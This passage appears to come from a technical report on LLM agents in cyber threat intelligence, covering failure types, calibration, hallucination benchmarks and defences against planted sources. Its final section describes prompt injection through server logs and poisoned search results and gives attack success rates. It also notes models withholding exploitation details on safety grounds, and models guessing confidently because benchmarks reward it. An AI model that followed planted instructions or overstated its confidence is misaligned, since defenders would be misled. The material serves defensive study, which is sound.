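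They sorted the general models' failures into three groups. Spurious correlation, found in 20% of cases, means treating things that appear together as if they were connected. Contradictory knowledge, found in 36%, means mishandling sources that disagree or are out of date. Constrained generalisation, found in 34%, means forcing a new or local case into a familiar pattern. One case could involve several failures. The table gives the more frequent subtypes, along with the co-mention error.

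| Failure | Example | General models | Security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | Trusts advisories that a patch is enough, despite others that warn of back doors left behind | 25.44% | 18.77% |
| Bias towards common cases | Reports ransomware when the advisory describes a banking trojan | 22.71% | 24.05% |
| Unseen patterns | Assigns a new mix of techniques to the nearest known group | 22.26% | 28.26% |
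| Temporal contradiction | Dates the first exploitation to 2022 when the advisory gives June 2024 | 17.53% | 9.66% |
| Confounding factors | Blames one group because of malware that several groups use | 13.60% | 17.67% |
| Suppressed detail | Leaves out, on safety grounds, that attackers are already using a flaw | 12.51% | 2.36% |
| Ignoring the environment | Recommends an upgrade that breaks the organisation's older software | 7.75% | 14.29% |
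| Co-mention | Links two things because one document lists both | 4.62% | 3.54% |
| Overfitted reasoning | Names a group from memory because of a familiar server name | 2.92% | 18.14% |

The security models handled disagreements and old evidence better but relied far more on memorised shortcuts. Their training could explain this, but so could their size, since several have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Either way, a model trained on past threat reports may have learned which group usually gets blamed.

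The percentages are rough because Meng and colleagues used similarity scores to classify most outputs as failures or not. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers compared each output with a reference text using scores such as BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. They sorted the outputs by score and had people inspect samples from each band, which came to fewer than 1.5% of the outputs at this stage. Software then labeled most of the rest based on their scores.

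Shared wording is a poor measure of truth. If the reference reads "Group A did not control the server", the false answer "Group A did control the server" shares almost all its words, while the correct answer "somebody else ran that machine" shares almost none. Human inspection of the samples corrects some of this, but only if right and wrong answers fall into different score ranges. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. It scored edited documents with software written for each type of document, and general similarity measures, including a judgement by GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in those scores.

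Four language models then assigned each failure to a subtype, and people settled the fewer than 1.8% of cases in which the models' answers differed or changed. The resulting shares are close to those from human annotation, at 13.86% against 13.98% for temporal contradiction. But the two methods could produce similar shares while assigning individual cases to different subtypes. The published rates are also inconsistent, because the security models' total for spurious correlation is 11.64%, while the rate for confounding factors, only one part of that total, is 17.67%.

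The test prompt also limited the models to the supplied material and barred browsing, so the rates exclude errors that arise during a search. The taxonomy is more useful than the exact numbers because reviewers can use it to decide which mistakes to look for.

### One bad inference, many false claims

Microsoft publishes security fixes in monthly bulletins, each of which can list dozens of flaws. Meng and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 had one of these bulletins and a threat report about attackers who exploited PrintNightmare (CVE-2021-34527), a flaw in the Windows printing service. GPT-5 concluded that the attackers had exploited every flaw in the bulletin.

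A single co-mention error can fill a report with false claims. Microsoft's bulletin for June 2025 covered 65 flaws, including one that attackers were already exploiting. An agent that reported every flaw on the list as exploited could make up to 64 false claims, each with a valid CVE number and a citation to a real page. These claims would pass every check that code can do alone, and a hospital might then treat all 65 patches as emergencies. The entailment test catches the error easily, because an entry in the bulletin shows only that Microsoft fixed the flaw.

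In the MOVEit case, the system made errors at three stages. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from many organisations. During the initial sorting, the system treated the attack as ordinary exploitation of Microsoft's web server software and overlooked the specific bug in MOVEit. It then attributed the attack to a group called Silence because of a malicious downloader called Truebot, although later evidence pointed only to a different group, Cl0p. Finally, it underestimated the damage because it analysed the attack as a typical ransomware attack on a single victim, but the attack spread through suppliers, and its victims included the payroll company Zellis and the BBC.

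Meng and colleagues argue that later stages receive early mistakes as facts and have little chance to correct them. This seems likely for the damage estimate, since a system that had identified the MOVEit bug could have looked for other users of the product. It is less clear for the attribution, because Truebot could have misled the system even if it had identified the bug correctly. A fair test would correct only the initial sorting, rerun the later stages and count the errors that disappear.

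Claim-by-claim checking would have to cover the earlier stages to stop this kind of error. A reviewer who sees only the final sentence about Silence may find a real citation that connects Silence with Truebot. But the sentence also relies on the unstated assumption that nobody else used Truebot, so the reviewer has to write that assumption down as a claim and look for evidence against it. The reviewer has to do the same for the assumption behind every "so" and "because" in the hospital draft.

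### Testing a conclusion by changing the details

Meng and colleagues also propose an automatic test, called a counterfactual consistency check, for spurious correlation and related errors. They assume that an attribution should depend on factors such as the attacker's techniques and malware, and should stay the same when incidental details such as the victim's industry change.

For the hospital case, software could run the check by making five copies of the evidence. It would change the hospitals to banks in one copy, and alter the country, the month, the reporting vendor or the size of the victims in the others. The model would then name the attacker from each copy. If it named Group A four times out of five, the consistency score would be 0.8. A score below a chosen threshold would flag the attribution for review. The check can also produce a new answer by combining the model's answers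 to all the copies, giving less weight to uncertain ones.

The combined answers beat a single ordinary run for all 15 models on all 28 tasks, by 0.012 to 0.125 on scales from 0 to 1. GPT-5's score for detecting false flags (evidence that attackers plant to implicate someone else) rose from 0.679 to 0.767, but its accuracy in naming the attacker rose only from 0.892 to 0.913. Meng and colleagues take the gains as proof that surface correlations caused the errors, but asking a model several times and combining the answers can raise scores by itself. Comparing the results with combined answers from several runs on the unedited evidence would show how much editing the details contributed.

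The larger difficulty is that dates and industries can be real evidence. If a hosting company moved 203.0.113.7 from Group A's customer account to a laboratory's in September, changing the date of a connection from August to October should change the conclusion. If a gang attacks only hospitals, replacing the hospitals with banks should make the model less confident. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a model switches from a named group to "unknown" when the report's date changes. They treat this as a sign of failure, but the model may be taking the date into account, which their own remedy for outdated evidence requires.

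A model can also pass the check while being wrong. Changing the hospitals to banks might expose a model that has memorised "hospital ransomware means Group A", but one that has memorised "this malware means Group A" will give the same answer for every copy. The check therefore needs a second step, in which software removes the evidence that should matter. If the model still names Group A without the shared malware settings, it was not relying on them.

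With those precautions, the check is useful for choosing which claims to review. An analyst decides which details are irrelevant to a claim, software changes only those details, and a person reviews the claim if it scores low. Claims that score high should still go through the other checks.

### Which fixes reduce which errors

Meng and colleagues then tried separate remedies for each subtype. Some change what the model receives (retrieval fixes), and others the instructions it follows while reasoning. For temporal contradictions, the retrieval fix favours recent, corroborated sources and presents the evidence in date order with clear labels. The instruction is to prefer newer evidence unless it is clearly weaker, and otherwise to give both claims with their dates. The results below are for the general models.

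| Failure | No fix | Retrieval only | Instructions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal contradiction | 17.53% | 4.25% | 10.45% | 2.55% |
| Conflicting reports | 25.44% | 6.82% | 14.56% | 4.15% |
| Confounding factors | 13.60% | 10.45% | 5.65% | 3.12% |
| Bias towards common cases | 22.71% | 18.45% | 12.34% | 9.56% |
| Unseen patterns | 22.26% | 19.56% | 11.45% | 7.85% |

Retrieval fixes alone cut temporal contradictions by about three-quarters, from 17.53% to 4.25%, and did almost as well on conflicting reports. This makes sense, because a model can't pick the newer of two claims without their dates. Instructions worked better for confounding factors and unseen patterns, where the documents may be fine but the model draws the wrong conclusion. With both fixes, unseen patterns still caused the general models to fail on nearly 8% of cases and the security models on 11%.

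These percentages have the same weaknesses as the original ones. Several of the instructions are also to abstain when evidence is limited, which can lower the failure rate because the model answers fewer questions. A team that copies the fixes should count abstentions as well as errors, and should sort evidence by the date of observation, not publication.

Several of the remedies work equally well as questions for a reviewer:

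- Does the source state a connection, or does it only mention both things?
- Is this address or tool distinctive of the group, or do many attackers use it?
- Is there evidence for each stage of the attack, or did the agent fill in the usual next step?
- Would the recommended action work on this organisation's systems?

The last question comes from cases such as Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. Meng and colleagues describe a model that recommended upgrading the program first. The advice was right in general, but the upgrade crashed applications at an organisation with custom plug-ins. The agent could not have learned about this from any vendor report, so the reviewer needs help from somebody who knows the local systems.

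### Damage from repeated editing

Even after a draft has passed every check, the agent can introduce new errors when asked to shorten it, reorder it or adapt it for another reader. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured this kind of damage with 19 models and documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, recipes and computer code.

One test for errors in a model's editing uses pairs of edits that cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original document. Software written for each field scores how much of the content survived, ignoring harmless changes such as writing 200 g as 0.2 kg. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

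| Content preserved | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The three best models in the test lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits. The average for all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved almost everything.

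The loss was less steady than the averages suggest. About 80% of it came from large drops, in which a model lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip, often after completing one almost perfectly. At least one such drop occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and in 55% of GPT-5.4's. Several clean revisions in a row therefore do not show that the next one will be clean.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter, while the stronger models mostly altered it. In a threat report, that could mean a complete list of addresses with one wrong digit, or a sentence missing the word "not".

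Longer documents were damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. The hardest operations were splitting, merging and classifying, which are common in threat intelligence. For example, an agent might sort indicators by hospital and later combine them into one list.

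The 25% does not mean that a quarter of the claims in an edited threat report will be false, because the test used demanding edits, counted the reversing step as an edit and gave some parts of each document more weight than others. Many reports also go through fewer than 20 revisions. All three models now have successors, and scores in this test have risen quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months apart. But the best models still lost 3% to 6% of the content after only two edits.

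Giving four models tools to read and write files and run code made them do worse by an average of six percentage points, partly because they often rewrote whole files instead of changing the relevant lines. Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools, and better tools might improve the results.

It is safer to keep the checked claims in a structured record and have the agent propose changes to individual sentences, with code applying those changes. Before release, code can compare the new version with the last checked one and list every changed number, date, name and identifier, along with added or missing words such as "not" and "probably". A reviewer then repeats the claim check for each changed sentence.

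## Measuring and stating confidence

Even when every claim in a draft matches its source, the head of security needs to know how likely each one is to be true. The sentence "Group A carried out the attack" doesn't show whether the probability is 55% or 95%.

### What "confidence" can refer to

People use the word "confidence" for several quantities, and a high value of one can go with a low value of another.

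| Quantity | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true | A 63% chance that Group A was responsible | It doesn't show how much evidence there is |
| Strength of the evidence | One vendor's inference, with some support from two others | Strong evidence can still leave the odds even |
| Token probability | The model gave "Group A" a probability of 0.98 | It is high whenever the source clearly names Group A, even wrongly |
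| Tone of the prose | "Group A carried out the attack" | Models write guesses just as firmly |

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Software can multiply the probabilities of a name's tokens to get a probability for the whole name. This measures how likely the model was to write that name, which depends on more than whether the name is correct. A name of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, gets only 0.81, so long names score lower than short ones. If the model is equally likely to write Lazarus or Hidden Cobra, each name gets about half the probability, even though many vendors use both for the same adversary.

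The confidence of 50 in the STIX record for Vendor B's claim stands for a credibility grade of 3, not a 50% chance that the claim is true.

### Probability words in ICD 203

US intelligence agencies separate the probability of a claim from the strength of its evidence. Their rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, which offers two sets of terms for the same probability ranges.

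| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A product that mixes the two sets of words must include a note that the paired words mean the same thing. Neither set has a word for 0% or 100%. Adjacent ranges share an end point, so an organisation has to decide whether 80% is "likely" or "very likely".

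The right word for the three reports that named Group A depends on how independent they are. It is "unlikely" (43%) if they all repeat Vendor B's post, "likely" (63%) if the two later vendors found some support of their own, and "very likely" (87%) if all three are independent. At 43%, "unlikely" may mislead readers, because Group A could still be the leading suspect. Giving the percentages for Group A and any rivals alongside the word avoids this.

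Analysts may also state a confidence level, such as "low confidence", which describes the basis for a judgement. This level can depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have low confidence that Group A was probably responsible" might lower the 63% because of the low confidence, although the analyst has already accounted for the thin evidence. Two sentences are clearer: "Group A was probably responsible for the August intrusion. We have low confidence in this judgement because it relies mainly on one vendor's interpretation of shared malware settings."

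The second sentence shows how easily the estimate could change. If the 63% rests on thin evidence, one new malware sample might move it to 30% or 90%, so it could be worth waiting a day before naming Group A. If it rests on a thorough investigation that still left doubt, waiting probably won't help much. The two statements aren't fully independent, because thin evidence rarely justifies "almost certain".

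ICD 203 doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so an organisation that uses these labels needs its own definitions. The explanation given with a label matters more than the label itself. ODNI asks analysts to state the causes of their uncertainty, the assumptions their argument depends on and, where appropriate, the signs that would change their judgement.

An agent should store the probability as a number and use ordinary code to convert it to the matching word. Otherwise a later edit could change "probably" to "almost certainly" without any new evidence.

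### Scoring stated probabilities

A stated probability is useful only if claims given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system falls short of this. Software groups past claims by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). On both measures, lower is better and zero is the best possible score.

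Suppose an agent makes ten attributions at 90% confidence and six are correct.

- Each correct one adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.
- The score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33.
- At a stated 60%, the same attributions would score (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30 when the agent states 90% confidence and zero when it states 60%. An agent that always answers 50% expresses no opinion and gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the overconfident agent's score.

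An agent that gives every attribution 60% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its scores don't help find the four errors. One that gave the six correct attributions 90% and the four wrong ones 10% would have a worse ECE, 0.10 instead of zero, but an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Buyers should therefore ask for both the ECE and the Brier score.

Ten cases are also too few to reliably detect slight overconfidence. An agent that is right 90% of the time will get eight or fewer out of ten right about a quarter of the time, so a score of eight is only weak evidence that an agent claiming 90% confidence is overconfident. A score of six is strong evidence, because an agent that is right 90% of the time will score six or lower only about 1% of the time.

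### When to abstain

The confidence an agent needs before answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores zero. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering gains p − (1 − p) × c points on average. This is better than abstaining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only above |
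|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

If a wrong attribution does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent shouldn't name a group when the attribution is only "likely" in ICD 203's terms.

Abstaining can also do harm, since the intruders may keep using a server while an analyst looks into it. If the penalty for abstaining is a, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c), which is 60% when c is 4 and a is 1. The hospital might therefore block an address for a day on a 63% probability that the intruders still control it, but refuse to name Group A publicly on the same probability.

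The thresholds work only with calibrated probabilities. The agent that stated 90% for ten attributions would pass the 80% threshold every time. If six were right and four wrong, it would score 6 − 16 = −10, while abstaining every time would score zero.

### Calibration on full threat reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested the accuracy, consistency and calibration of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports. The reports averaged 3,009 words and covered campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. The models had to extract the group, the campaign (the group's name and a start date), any CVE numbers and the attack vector (how the attackers got in, such as a malicious email attachment).

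The paper reports an overall precision of 0.76, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 in earlier studies that used single sentences or short paragraphs. It doesn't attribute the 0.76 to a particular model, but Gemini and Mistral both averaged about 0.76 across the four kinds of information, while GPT-4o averaged 0.70. Precision ranged from 0.53 for GPT-4o on attack vectors to 0.89 for Gemini and Mistral on group names. Mezzi and colleagues attribute the lower precision to long reports also mentioning other groups and earlier campaigns, which a model can mistake for the main subject. That is plausible, but the earlier studies also used different texts and tasks, so length may not account for the whole gap.

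The researchers then tried few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on labelled reports. Few-shot prompting raised precision on CVE numbers by six or seven percentage points but lowered it on group names by three to seven. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's precision on attack vectors from 0.68 to 0.89 but lowered it on campaigns from 0.77 to 0.61. The fine-tuned scores for GPT-4o and Mistral are identical in every entry across two tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

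To measure consistency, the researchers gave each model the same input ten times, with randomness set to its minimum, and calculated how much the overall scores varied. The intervals around the extraction scores were at most 0.03 wide. When the models had to describe groups from a name, a short description and what they had learned in training, the widest interval was 0.06. The researchers did not count how many answers changed, and individual answers may have varied more than the overall scores, because a new error in one report can cancel out a correction in another.

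Some scores were stable but low. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o classified groups by type, such as criminal or state-backed, with 44% precision and no measurable variation between runs. It probably repeated the same mistakes.

Of the three models, only GPT-4o supplied the token probabilities needed to measure calibration. Each cell below gives GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE), then its Brier score.

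| Extracted information | No examples | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| CVE numbers | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Attack vector | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |

Before any examples or further training, only group names had a Brier score better than 0.25, the score for stating 50% confidence every time. For campaigns, a precision of 0.72 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 would fit a model that was about 97% confident on average. Examples never improved calibration in extraction, and fine-tuning improved it only for CVE numbers. Fine-tuning harmed calibration most when GPT-4o had to recall which flaws a group had exploited. Its ECE rose from 0.15 to 0.91, so it was almost certain of answers that were almost all wrong.

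The scores for attack vectors, an ECE of 0.13 and a Brier score of 0.46, are hard to interpret together. This combination is possible if the software grouped predictions into confidence ranges so broad that overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out, but the paper doesn't describe the ranges. The two measures may also have counted partly correct answers differently.

All three models are now old. Newer ones are better at extraction in some tests, although 15% of the entities gpt-5.4 returned in CTIFoundry's tests were still wrong. Calibration can also get worse as accuracy improves. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's precision on CVE numbers rose from 0.67 to 0.74, but its ECE worsened from 0.28 to 0.35. The 2025 figures are therefore a good reason to measure a new model's calibration, but they can't be used to estimate it.

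### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. That sets c to zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is why overconfidence persists. In their example, two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it doesn't know and the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher on nearly every major test, so developers who train models to do well on those tests also train them to guess.

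Some errors begin earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at telling true statements from plausible false ones. The bound assumes that there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones and that the model is roughly calibrated after pretraining.

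For example, if somebody's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no way to tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Its guesses about whether a given date is true will be no better than chance, an error rate of 50%, so nearly all the dates it writes will be wrong. Facts that appear only once are almost as hard to learn. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Details of an obscure threat group that only one vendor has described may be similarly hard to learn.

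Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search. They propose changing how the main tests treat uncertainty, and argue that adding more hallucination tests would do little while the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

The argument shows that guessing is rewarded, but not how much of the overconfidence this causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters also encourage overconfidence, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Many developers train models on such preferences, so new scoring rules for tests would not remove this incentive.

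*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But the proof counts any difference between the model's output and the correct output as a hallucination. That appears to include "I don't know", whereas Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always gives this answer makes no errors. So the proof implies that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model can still say it doesn't know instead of guessing.

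*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, models have some usable information about their own uncertainty that their prose doesn't convey.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that penalizes wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models could not search and were told to answer only if confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so c is 1. A separate hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right.

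GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at launch, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku was far less accurate, at 16%, but scored about −6 because its hallucination rate was only 26%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive score in late 2025. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones, despite being told to answer only if confident.

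Scores have risen much higher since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. This lowers most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

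Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% against Gemini 4 Carbon's 11%, though Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly, since a model that answers nothing has a rate of zero. Argon isn't among the top three on the main score, so it can have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

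Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. We can combine the published figures to estimate Fable's and Carbon's results per 100 questions, and what each would score if the penalty for a wrong answer were different.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 36 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 68 | 59 |
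| Score if it costs 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score if it costs 4 | −20 | 40 |

When Fable doesn't give a right answer, it still gives a wrong one about 70% of the time instead of declining. It is the better model if mistakes are harmless, but much worse if the penalty for a mistake is four times the reward for a right answer. Fable might have declined more often if its instructions had stated this penalty.

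Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, a step towards the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall index, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%.

### What a recall test shows about an agent that can search

AA-Omniscience measures what a model remembers, but the right response to the hospital question is to search. Jackson and colleagues argue that the test is still relevant because a model that misjudges what it knows may skip a search it needs or run one it doesn't. Background knowledge also helps a model understand acronyms and write good queries. They suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which guess less despite knowing less, may suit work with tools.

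However, the test can't measure what an agent does after it searches. An agent may recognise that it doesn't know who attacked the hospitals, then find Vendor B's post and repeat the vendor's mistake. Recent models often repeated false information in this way in the tests with altered search results. A hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't mean that 4% of the claims in a threat report will be false. The test also has no category for threat intelligence, where facts change faster than in most of the fields it covers.

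### Three ways to get a confidence figure

A security team can estimate an agent's confidence by asking it the same question several times, asking it for a percentage, or correcting its figures using its past results.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question perhaps ten times and counting how often the answers agree. It is good at exposing unstable guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The runs need some randomness, because near-identical runs will agree even when the answer is wrong. The software also has to recognise different names for the same group before counting the answers.

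Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence when they can all make the same error. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, but the correct answer is 1. If all ten runs read Vendor B's post, all ten may name Group A, and their agreement wouldn't show that the post is right. A better check is to have each run search afresh and to withhold Vendor B's post from some of them. If Group A disappears from those answers, the attribution depends on the post. If it remains, a reviewer still has to check whether the other sources copied the post.

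Asking the agent for a percentage takes almost no extra work and is possible with any model, including those that don't provide token probabilities. But the model generates that percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, after training that may have rewarded a confident manner. The good results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open questions, such as who attacked a hospital, which come with no list of possible answers. The percentage is best treated as a raw score until the team has compared it with outcomes. The same applies to confidence figures from detection tools. Reviewers may trust any of these numbers too readily.

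To recalibrate, the team makes that comparison using past claims it has since confirmed or refuted. It groups them by stated confidence and finds out how many in each group were right. If 60% of the claims stated at 90% were right, software changes 90% to 60% on future claims. In the example of the ten attributions, this would lower the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24. But the claims would still all have the same figure, so recalibration would not help a reviewer find the wrong ones. Repeated sampling might help, if answers varied more for some questions than for others.

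Mezzi and colleagues say that correction methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to past results, can't be used with closed models because the makers withhold the raw scores behind the token probabilities. But a team can fit a similar curve to the percentages an agent states or to the share of runs that agree.

Recalibration needs enough confirmed cases of the kind of information being corrected. If 60% of a group of claims were right, the 95% margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way with ten claims and about 10 points with 100. GPT-4o's ECE ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across the four kinds of information, so a single correction would be wrong for some of them. Its ECE for campaigns nearly doubled after fine-tuning, which suggests that a team should redo the correction whenever the model changes.

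These requirements are realistic for indicators and CVE numbers, which analysts can often check within days. They are seldom realistic for attributions, because most attributions are never confirmed and a correction based on indicators may not apply to them. A person should therefore set the probability that Group A was responsible. The agent can help by listing the evidence, the other groups that might be responsible and the findings that would change the estimate.

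## Guarding against planted and manipulated sources

The methods for weighing evidence and setting confidence mostly assume that errors in sources are honest mistakes. But the gang that broke into the hospitals can plant some of the evidence the agent reads. It can post on criminal forums, start a security blog, leave another gang's tools behind, and choose the usernames that appear in the hospitals' logs.

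Even the possibility of planted sources weakens honest ones. Suppose that 90% of harmless servers have a post calling them harmless, and 10% of malicious servers have one by mistake. Finding such a post multiplies the odds that a server is harmless by nine. Now suppose attackers also publish such a post for half of their own servers, and readers can't tell the difference. The share of malicious servers with a post rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or 55%, so finding one multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.6.

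Manipulation takes three main forms.

| Form | Hospital example | What a checker could notice |
|---|---|---|
| False content | A blog post says that 203.0.113.7 belongs to a software company | Only that other evidence contradicts it |
| Hidden instructions (prompt injection) | An intruder types an order to the model into a login form, and the server logs it | Text that tries to direct the model |
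| A poisoned store | The false blog post enters the hospital's document store and turns up in later searches | An entry from a source that nobody has vetted |

### Fabricated reports and false flags

In an early experiment described by Palmieri and colleagues, Ranade and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write fake threat reports. Ten security professionals labelled a mixture of real and fake texts, and accepted 79% of the fakes and 74% of the real texts as true. They couldn't look anything up, so the experiment shows that style doesn't reveal a fake, but it didn't test whether checking would expose one. One fake placed APT41, a Chinese group, in Moscow, an error that a quick search would have revealed. Current models write far more fluently than GPT-2, so style is probably an even poorer guide now.

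In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group exposed state-backed attackers who had created fake accounts and a blog about software flaws to win security researchers' trust. They had faked at least one of the exploits they claimed to have. An agent that treats every published exploit as proof of danger would report such a fake as real, and an analyst who runs the code to test it may infect their own machine.

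*ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) cites a well-known false flag, the Olympic Destroyer malware of 2018. Its makers deliberately gave it features of the Lazarus Group's malware, but researchers now attribute it to a different group, Sandworm. Vendor B's case against Group A could be wrong for the same reason, because it relies on malware settings that other intruders could have copied.

Attackers can also publish a false report before an attack. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) wrote a fictional blog post that called a domain harmless, as an attacker might before using it. When they asked a language model about the domain, it found the post and answered that the domain was harmless. One claim the model relied on, that no antivirus product flagged the domain, would be true of almost any new domain.

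A single false page can mislead an agent even when the truth is easy to find. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), the accuracy of six leading models collapsed when one plausible false article was placed at the top of the search results. The models had unrestricted access to truthful pages but searched little further, and their stated confidence was badly miscalibrated.

### Instructions hidden in logs and pages

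A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that appear in the evidence. Server logs are especially exposed because they record text that visitors send, including the web address requested, the username tried and the browser name. An intruder can therefore use a single request to attack a server and plant instructions for the model that will read the log.

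Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, using artificial logs. Each test included 120 attack records, each with text planted in one field. The model had to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. The table shows how often the two most effective kinds of planted text made the model dismiss or play down an attack.

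| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, suspicious words removed | Marked, fixed choice of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: false claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify: forged end of the log | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise: false claim of authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise: forged end of the log | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
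| Recommend: false claim of authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend: forged end of the log | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable, which matters because agents often summarise long search results before reasoning about them. Most of the altered summaries omitted the attack or played it down, and few described it as harmless, so software that looks only for a "harmless" verdict would miss most of them.

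Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate of planted text fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the best defence. These averages include two kinds of planted text that hardly ever worked. For the two kinds in the table, the rate fell from about half to about a quarter. One of the ineffective kinds was labelled as encoded but wasn't, so the test provides little evidence about real encoding.

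GPT-4o-mini could only write an answer, whereas Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models as agents that could read cloud logs and issue commands, which the test software intercepted. He hid commands in the logs, many presented as routine repair instructions, and ran 160 trials per model. The table gives results for five models.

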